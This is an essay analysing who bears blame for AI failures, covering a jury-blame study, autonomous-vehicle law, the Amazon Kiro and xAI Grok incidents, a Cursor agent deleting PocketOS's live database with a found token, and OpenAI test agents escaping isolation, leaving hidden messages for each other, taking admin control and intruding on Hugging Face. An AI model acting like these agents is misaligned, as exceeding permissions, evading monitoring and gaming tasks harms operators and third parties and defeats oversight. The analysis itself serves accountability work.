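Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. People gave the AI some of the fault in 97 of 389 judgments of individual cases (25 percent). They did so much more often in the two cases where the company had clearly contributed to the harm (37 and 40 percent) than in the other two (10 and 16 percent).

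The company might seem the natural party to take over the AI's share, as an employer takes over an employee's. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73 percent), at least part of it went to the victim or the user instead. Three participants who started from the same division of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript show the range:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
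| One participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant in the second row gave the AI's whole share to the company. The one in the third row kept everyone's shares in proportion, which counts toward the 73 percent but hardly shows a bias against the victim. The one in the last row moved blame from the company to the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000, that answer would cost the victim $15,000 more than the one in the second row. Shifts like this, beyond what proportional scaling would explain, occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

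The 27 percent is the better measure, and it applies only to the minority of judgments that blamed the AI. Real jurors also deliberate together, and they never assign the AI a share of blame that they must later take back. The study is therefore modest evidence that people tend to blame those near a machine for its failures. It does suggest that a lawyer suing the company behind an AI system should explain early that the company is responsible for what the system does, because some jurors won't assume it.

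The researchers also tested whether people change their findings when they learn the financial consequences. They told some participants about rules under which a small change in the percentage of fault makes a large difference to who pays, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50 percent at fault. These participants crossed such a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 percent), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among those who hadn't heard about the rules. Those who crossed and gave a reason usually offered a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money.

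### Moving responsibility to a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 establishes in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Before people can use it as a self-driving car, a company (the "authorised self-driving entity") must take responsibility for its driving. This will usually be the car's maker or the developer of its software.

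While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light. The user is still responsible for other matters, such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts. The car can also signal the user to take over. Once a set warning period has passed, the user is legally the driver again, even if they were asleep.

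Regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorization, but it doesn't take on the driver's criminal liability for each mistake. It does commit a crime if it gives regulators false or incomplete information about safety, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't need to prove what was wrong with the software.

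The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both had to watch the road. British drivers of cars like McGee's remain fully responsible. So the Act removes the moral crumple zone from cars that can drive themselves but not from cars that only seem to, where complacency does the most harm. It does, however, make it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which might well cover a video like Tesla's. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

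### Recalling a fleet's mistake

Police or a court can deal with an individual driver who makes a mistake, but an error in driving software is likely to recur in every car with that software in the same situation. Uber's other Volvo test cars had the same software as the one that killed Herzberg, so they were just as likely to misjudge a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

American law requires a maker that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recall every affected vehicle and fix it for free. If the defect is in software, the fix is often an update that the cars download. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

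As with the valuation firm's false rent figures, the pattern may be visible only in the total. If the software wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500 and the fleet meets 10,000 a month, the fleet will commit 20 violations a month, but each car will average nearly 13 years between violations.

Weak safeguards against driver inattention can be treated as a defect in the car. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. NHTSA has since expanded a separate investigation, into how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility, to 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek describes the expanded investigation as one step short of a forced recall.

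A recall doesn't establish negligence, since even a careful company can release software with an unforeseeable defect. The company's conduct after it learns of the defect is better evidence. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, before the formal recall, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that some of the roughly 20 violations it had recorded that school year came after the updates. Retraining would be a reasonable response to one driver who failed to stop for a bus, but a company whose fleet keeps passing buses after its software has supposedly been fixed also has to explain how it tested the fix.

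## Companies that blamed an employee

Federal investigators examined the crash in Tempe, and a jury heard evidence about the one in Key Largo. But when an AI tool breaks a company's own systems, outsiders usually don't investigate, so the public has only the company's explanation and whatever employees tell reporters. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both blamed failures of this kind on something an employee did. They may well have been right about the employee, but a company can be at fault too.

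### The outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer in one of its two regions in mainland China. Customers use the service to track their spending. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Kiro, which can run commands as well as write code, deleted the environment the service ran in and rebuilt it.

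The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing the newspaper, that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could make them without it. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

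Amazon told reporters the cause was "user error, not AI error". In its published reply, it blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. No customer had contacted Amazon about the interruption. Amazon first said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements and the employees' account could be true if the second failure affected only an internal system.

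Amazon also called the involvement of AI a coincidence. That is hard to judge without knowing how much of the work AI tools were doing. If they were involved in 60 percent of all changes and were no riskier than manual work, they would also be involved in about 60 percent of the outages caused by changes. One outage involving Kiro is therefore weak evidence of whether Kiro is riskier than a person. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates that would let anyone check.

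Arguing about whether to blame the AI or the user also distracts from the company's role. Even if Amazon's reply is correct, the engineer held permissions that Amazon's systems had granted, nobody had noticed that they were too broad, and no second person had to approve the change. These are latent conditions in Reason's terms, and they left little to catch any error an engineer made.

AWS later trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. In The Decoder's view, these changes are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. They do show that a safeguard was available. But American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them, and a company can reasonably learn from a first accident.

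### A briefing note in March

A similar argument followed a few weeks later over Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages in one week. Amazon discussed them at a regular operations meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

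Somebody may have made the deletion to protect a product Amazon sells, or because they had checked the draft and found it was wrong. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

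This explanation is more informative than the February one. Amazon still called the mistake a user error, but added that "our systems allowed" it to have a broader impact than it should have. The outdated wiki is also an organizational problem, because another engineer who asked the same question might have received the same bad advice. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's impression can't show how common this is, but if it is common, mandatory peer review will catch fewer mistakes than Amazon expects.

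### Who changed Grok's instructions?

xAI's chatbot, Grok, works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He added that this person had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

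On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this as an example of a system prompt causing undesirable behavior. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its code review process to make an unauthorized change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

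In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. A company can tell its engineers to get a review, or it can have its software block any change that a second person hasn't approved. In February, on Babuschkin's account, one person's idea reached every user without anyone else looking at it. In May, xAI had a review process, but at least one person could bypass it. It is unknown whether that person was a junior engineer or one of the few people with emergency access. Most companies let somebody bypass the normal process in a crisis, so a bypass by someone with emergency access would be less damning than one that any engineer could have managed.

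A third failure came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours. The company apologized and didn't single out an employee, although someone must have written the update and others could have tested it.

### When it happens again

After one failure, "an employee broke the rules" may be the most likely explanation. A second failure of the same kind makes it much less likely to be the whole explanation. Suppose an outsider starts out 80 percent confident that a company's controls are sound. With sound controls, the chance of another such failure within three months is 2 percent, and with weak ones it is 30 percent. If a second failure happens, the probability that the controls are weak rises from 20 percent to

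(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 79 percent.

If nothing happens for three months, it falls only to about 15 percent. These numbers are invented, but an outsider will generally learn less from a quiet period than from a repeat, because even a company with weak controls usually gets through three months without trouble.

The February incident also gave xAI notice that one employee could alter what Grok told millions of people. The company had less than three months before the repeat, but that was still ample time to require a second approval for edits to a text file.

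The two failures need similar causes, though, to be good evidence of a single faulty process. xAI's first two have them, since in both cases somebody changed the prompt without effective review. Amazon's December outage and March incident are weaker evidence because they happened in different parts of the company, and one involved excessive permissions while the other involved bad advice. The disputed second AWS outage would be much stronger evidence, because the engineers reportedly didn't need a second approval in that case either, so it matters whether it counts as an AWS outage.

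### A defense from workplace safety law

American workplace safety law has a test for companies that say an employee was to blame. Suppose a roofer unhooks a safety harness and falls. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that enforces safety rules at work, cites the employer. The employer can answer with the defense of unpreventable employee misconduct, which has four elements:

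1. it had a work rule that would have prevented the violation;
2. it had communicated the rule to its employees;
3. it had taken steps to discover violations;
4. it had enforced the rule when it found them.

In most of the country, the employer has to prove all four elements. A roofing company with a harness rule in its handbook will lose the defense if it never inspected its sites, or if its foremen saw unhooked harnesses every week and said nothing. The defense is harder to use when a supervisor broke the rule, since that suggests the company didn't take it seriously. Butler Snow, the law firm whose partner added false citations from ChatGPT, would have done well on the first two elements. It might have had trouble with the third, because it audited its lawyers' old filings only after the scandal.

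The defense is useful for sorting what is known about Amazon and xAI, although it doesn't apply to a broken billing tool or a chatbot that produces bad output.

| Element | Amazon, December 2025 | xAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule existed | Doubtful: AWS normally required a second approval, but reportedly not from these engineers | Yes, according to xAI |
| Employees knew the rule | Unknown: AWS added training afterwards | Unknown |
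| The company looked for violations | Unknown: nobody had corrected the excess permissions | Doubtful: users found the February change, and xAI promised constant monitoring only after May |
| The company enforced the rule | Unknown | Unknown |

The defense requires misconduct, which is a problem for Amazon even before the first element. An engineer who used permissions the company had granted, on a change that needed no second approval, may not have broken any rule. In that case, "user error" would describe a mistake that Amazon's own arrangements allowed, and the defense would fail.

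xAI has a better case on paper. By its own account it had a rule, and somebody evaded it. But the unknown entries count against a company that has to prove all four elements, and xAI has published nothing about how it trained its staff, how often it checked for unreviewed changes or whether it had ever disciplined anyone. Both companies may have good evidence on these points. They would need to produce it before anyone else could accept that the employee was the problem.

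### Blameless reviews and their critics

Engineers at software companies often investigate failures without blaming anyone. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, helped popularize this practice, known as the blameless review, in a 2012 essay. After an outage, the people involved write down what they saw, what they expected and what they did, without fear of punishment. The group assembles a timeline, asks why each action seemed sensible at the time, and assigns someone to fix each weakness it finds.

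The main argument for blameless reviews is that investigations depend on what the people who were there report. If an engineer expects to lose their job for admitting that they approved Kiro's plan without reading it, they may say that the tool acted unexpectedly, and the company will fix the wrong thing. Amazon has its own version of these reviews, the Correction of Error process, which it mentioned in its February reply. AWS tells teams in its published guidance not to use the process to find someone to blame. But Amazon's public statement about the same outage began by citing user error. Babuschkin's post about the former OpenAI employee was even further from a blameless review.

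One objection to blameless reviews is that they let careless people escape consequences. An engineer who has twice deleted a live system after ignoring a warning is a danger to colleagues and customers, and another improvement to the warning message is unlikely to help. Colleagues who follow the rules may also resent a system that treats them the same as those who don't.

Safety researchers propose a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but still allows discipline in some cases. In a widely used version by David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, managers console someone who made a simple slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognizing it or in the belief that it was justified, and discipline someone who knowingly took a serious and unjustifiable risk. The last group seems to be small in at least aviation maintenance, where about 90 percent of quality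 lapses were blameless, according to Reason's 2000 paper.

If many AWS engineers were letting Kiro work unsupervised, and managers were counting how often they used it, the engineer in the December outage probably needs coaching. The managers who set the usage target may need it too. The xAI employee who evaded code review in May looks more like a candidate for discipline, unless people there routinely evaded it. Punishing either employee would not make it harder for the next person to do the same thing.

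The weak point of a just culture is that somebody has to decide which errors deserve blame. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written a book on the subject, argues that who makes that decision matters more than exactly where they draw the line. A manager who set the usage target has an interest in deciding that the engineer was reckless.

### The records an investigator needs

Whoever does the sorting needs evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for analyzing incidents with AI agents that borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other industries. It divides causes into three kinds:

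- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. They include unclear instructions, misleading documents and access to more tools than the task requires.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The researchers use the term for observable behavior and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

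In the December outage, the excess permissions were a contextual factor. Deleting a live environment looks like a planning error, but it could also have been an error of understanding if the information available to Kiro didn't distinguish the live system from a disposable copy. Better labels would help with an error of understanding, but not if Kiro had already identified the system as live and deleted it anyway.

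Investigators need three sets of records to tell such causes apart. Activity logs contain the prompts, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, with the time of each. System documentation includes the agent's exact version and change history. Tool records show what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and which errors occurred. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the less sensitive parts and companies to keep the rest for investigators who ask.

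The logs may not be kept long enough. According to the paper, Anthropic at the time kept logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when its usage policies were violated. The *Financial Times* published its story about two months after the December outage, so an outsider who read it and asked for logs kept for 30 days would have been too late. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where an agent can do serious damage, such as when it has access to somebody's accounts. This would reduce users' privacy, because the same logs contain their prompts and personal information.

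The framework also has a gap on organizational fault. The aviation system it cites as a model has four levels, the top two of which are organizational influences and unsafe supervision. The framework's three categories for AI agents have no direct counterpart to these. An investigator could record that Kiro had too much access and never ask why an engineer could use it without a second approval, or whether the 80 percent target had made people less careful. To answer those questions, the investigator would also need the approval rules in force that day, the history of the engineer's permissions, and the managers' messages about the target.

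### Blaming the tool

A company can also blame the AI. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in about nine seconds. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and PocketOS and Railway later said the data had been recovered.

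PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, with the subtitle "It Confessed in Writing". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why it broke them. A language model that has just received an accusation and a record of events will readily write an apology that fits both. Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes out before acting doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

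TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let a single command erase a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation, and its tokens had broad permissions. These are good criticisms of Railway, and Cursor should have to explain why its agent ignored the rules. But PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and apparently had no recent backup anywhere else. How much that counts against PocketOS depends partly on whether it knew what the token could do.

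PocketOS had forbidden the agent to take this kind of action but had also given it the means to do so. A written rule is a weak control on a person in a hurry, and the same seems true for an agent. By contrast, Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer whose agent wiped a website and its database, faulted himself. Nolan reports that he told readers he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

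Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, objects to blaming AI agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said that companies had announced that agents broke loose, and that in many cases the audit trails then showed that the agents had done what people instructed them to do. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he added.

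Ferguson is right that software can't bear responsibility, but the comparison with a hammer works less well for PocketOS, where nobody asked for the deletion. It also doesn't settle which person should answer for the harm. At Amazon, it would place responsibility on the engineer who used the tool, which is the "user error" explanation again. That would leave out the people who provided the tool and told the engineer to use it every week.

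Ferguson's remarks aren't law either. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed penalizing the maker of an AI writing tool merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews, so he doesn't think a developer is liable for everything its product makes possible. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails will in practice require companies to log who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Ezell and colleagues want many of the same records.

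### Whom managers and workers blame

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organizations haven't decided who is responsible. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders, and 37 percent said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear, according to Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*. Managers in a Wharton study also said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI fails, as Bramwell (2026) notes in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* Other studies have variously pointed to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board, according to Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*

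Workers seem more inclined to blame the people in charge. In September, TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes an experiment in the survey, in which each worker read about a faulty safety procedure whose author varied at random.

| How the company produced the procedure | Workers who blamed company leaders or the safety department |
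|---|---|
| AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it | 56% |
| A person wrote it | 49% |
| AI wrote it and a person reviewed it | 39% |

When nobody had reviewed the AI's draft, only 9 percent blamed the employee who had handled the document. If about 170 people read each version, chance could easily explain the 7-point gap between the first two rows, but probably not the 17-point gap between the first and the last. Adding a reviewer therefore seems to reduce the blame placed on the company's leaders. That is fair if the review was serious, but leaders would get the same benefit without a serious review, from a reviewer who had four minutes and no knowledge of the AI.

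Company leaders and their staff may disagree about whether a review takes place. In the same survey, 74 percent of leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. Some workers may be unaware of reviews that happen, but the safety professionals' answers are harder to dismiss because many safety professionals would presumably do the reviews themselves.

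A common recommendation is to name one person as the owner of each AI agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this can shift blame onto an employee with little power to stop the agent. Much depends on how much authority the owner has. Appointing a safety lead helped the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, but that lead could change any file in the project. An owner at AWS would have needed similar authority to narrow Kiro's permissions or require a second approval, even if that meant missing the 80 percent target.

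## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Amazon and xAI, OpenAI can't point to an employee whose action set off the failure, because nobody there told the agents to attack another company. Its staff set up the test, received warnings and decided whether to let it continue, so any human fault lies in those decisions or in the process behind them.

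Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. A company under investigation has reasons to present itself well, so the report's admissions are its most useful part.

### Who set up the test

OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do without them. That is a sensible reason, but it left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

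Testing the models' abilities did not justify weak monitoring. OpenAI's products have an automatic reviewer that looks for dangerous actions by agents. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of them. A version that only alerted staff would have used computing power and raised some false alarms but would not have lowered the models' scores.

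The choice of tasks also made trouble more likely. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its findings, the company reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some tasks may have no known solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion, 93 percent came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

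(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and they went to Hugging Face to look for answers. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to stop, but it would then have learned less about its models' limits.

### What staff knew, and when

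Before the intrusion, agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal software service. Agents that were supposed to be offline had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw both in late May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents | OpenAI reports no alert |
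| May 26 | Reached the internet despite the controls | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and blocked the flaws they knew of |
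| July 7 | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| July 16–17 | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected |
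| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted an investigation |
| July 20–21 | – | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, stopped the test and made a public statement |

OpenAI shut down the research model over the following days and published its technical report five weeks later. In the report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

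### When a surprise became a failure to act

It would be harsh to blame OpenAI for being surprised on May 26, since the company calls the July intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization. But the team that saw the forbidden internet access had learned that the isolation didn't work, and the safety of later tests depended on that isolation. OpenAI hasn't said whom the team told. If the team told nobody, one of its members may have been careless, or OpenAI may have had no rule about where to report such failures.

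The first known decision about the test dates from June 27. Applying Reason's substitution test to the on-call staff would require knowing whether they had the authority to stop a test and written criteria for doing so, and how many alerts they were handling. If they had investigated 300 other alerts that month and found them all harmless, their advice would be easier to understand.

The case against OpenAI is much stronger by July 7. Responders had confirmed that agents had taken control of an internal service. They responded and reported one of the flaws to the software's maker, but they treated the problem as faulty software, when the larger problem was a group of agents that kept looking for faults. The agents had got past OpenAI's controls in different ways in May and June. Anyone who knew about both incidents had good reason to expect a third, which came the day after the tests resumed.

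OpenAI had also trained the research model during the period when agents could pass messages and reach the internet. Clearing the old message board did not remove anything the model had learned, and agents running on that model rebuilt the board in July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may excuse them personally, but it is a weak excuse for the company, because one team had seen the messages six weeks earlier and responders had found the board only eight days before. The judges in *Bank of New England* rejected a similar excuse. So this seems to have become an organizational failure by July 7 at the latest, and the failure to pass on the warning probably began in late May.

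### Why computer-crime law doesn't fit

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. California's equivalent requires knowing access. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, the engineer would probably have committed a crime, and OpenAI might also have been guilty under *respondeat superior*. But no employee is known to have had that intent, so prosecutors have nothing to attribute to the company.

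The agents' reasoning doesn't fill the gap, because an agent is not a person in law. During the intrusion, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". Those words would be strong evidence of a guilty mind if an employee had written them, but coming from an agent they are mainly evidence that somebody reading its reasoning could have spotted the problem.

A prosecutor might instead argue recklessness, which generally means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer, so recklessness about whether an agent will break in isn't enough.

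Even under a broader statute, prosecutors would need to identify a person who was reckless. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident apparently didn't know what the team had seen in May, and nobody has shown that the team had any say in restarting the tests. Pooling what these people knew wouldn't show that any of them had consciously taken the risk. Proving willful blindness would require evidence that someone strongly suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and deliberately avoided finding out.

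The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to demonstrate weaknesses in its security. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged how fast the program would spread, and it crashed computers around the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to damage them.

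Like Morris, OpenAI's staff started software that did much more than they expected. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff put up barriers to keep the agents out of them. They told the agents to attack software, but only the targets in the test. The comparison would be closer if an employee had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face on July 12 and left them running to see how far they would get. Nothing public suggests that anyone did. If someone had, a court would still have to decide whether letting a test run counts as intentionally accessing a computer.

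Under systems intentionality, Bant's theory that a company's systems reveal its state of mind, a court wouldn't need to find a guilty employee. It would look at a system in which OpenAI told agents to attack software, switched off safeguards, set tasks that might be impossible, and restarted the tests two days after confirming a break-in. It would also consider the barriers OpenAI built and repaired, which don't belong in a system designed to enter other companies' computers. On that evidence, recklessness seems a better description than intention. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim a mistake if it had continued in the same way through dozens of known escapes. American courts haven't adopted the theory, though, and the hacking statute would still require intentional access.

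### Could Hugging Face sue for negligence?

Negligence doesn't require a guilty mind, so it fits these events better. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI could foresee this general kind of harm, but wouldn't have to show that it could foresee the exact route the agents took. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and it attributes the incident to a rare combination of events. This is a good argument that it couldn't foresee the route, but it is less persuasive about the general risk, because OpenAI also describes cheating by agents as a common problem in training and testing, and this test consisted of attacking software.

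The cheapest precaution was probably to keep the tests paused for longer after July 5. Suppose, using invented figures, that two more weeks would have cost OpenAI $500,000 in delays and that the intrusion cost Hugging Face and others $10 million. Under the Hand formula, the longer pause was worth it if it removed at least a 5 percent chance of an intrusion. Agents had already escaped twice, so a 5 percent chance seems low.

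OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on July 20. Like AWS's later repairs, the block doesn't prove earlier negligence, but if OpenAI disputes that the precaution was feasible, a court can consider the block as evidence that it was.

OpenAI might also say that its monitoring was normal for the industry. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This evidence would help OpenAI but, as with Tesla, would not settle the matter.

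Causation may be easier to prove here than in an ordinary hacking case. A company whose carelessness lets a hacker in can often blame the hacker, since another person's deliberate crime may break the legal connection between the carelessness and the harm. No independent criminal was involved in this intrusion, but OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's systems had flaws and that some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. A jury might assign Hugging Face a share of the fault for the flaws.

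The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim is that a court might treat much of Hugging Face's loss as purely financial, and negligence claims for that kind of loss often fail. Hugging Face had to investigate the breach, replace credentials and repair its systems. The hacking statute also allows civil suits, but a plaintiff must prove a violation, and the statute rules out claims for negligent software design. A contract claim might be simpler, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but it would depend on the contract's terms.

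Hugging Face may not want to sue in any case. OpenAI's first public statement presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident. If a victim settles privately or does nothing, a court never examines the process that harmed it. A finding about OpenAI as an organization would then most likely come from public authorities.

### California's suit

State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in an August 4 letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight".

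On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI Group PBC, its business arm. The intrusion apparently fell below the threshold at which the state's law on frontier developers requires a report, and Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older, more general laws.

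One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie. The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a category that traditionally covers harms such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. Neither claim requires proof that an employee meant to break into Hugging Face.

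Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before. Ignoring a sign is a different fault from missing one. Somebody who ignores a sign has seen it and chosen to do nothing, while a company can miss a sign because its monitoring is poor or its teams don't talk to each other. OpenAI's own timeline better supports the explanation that it missed the signs, except perhaps for the decision on June 27.

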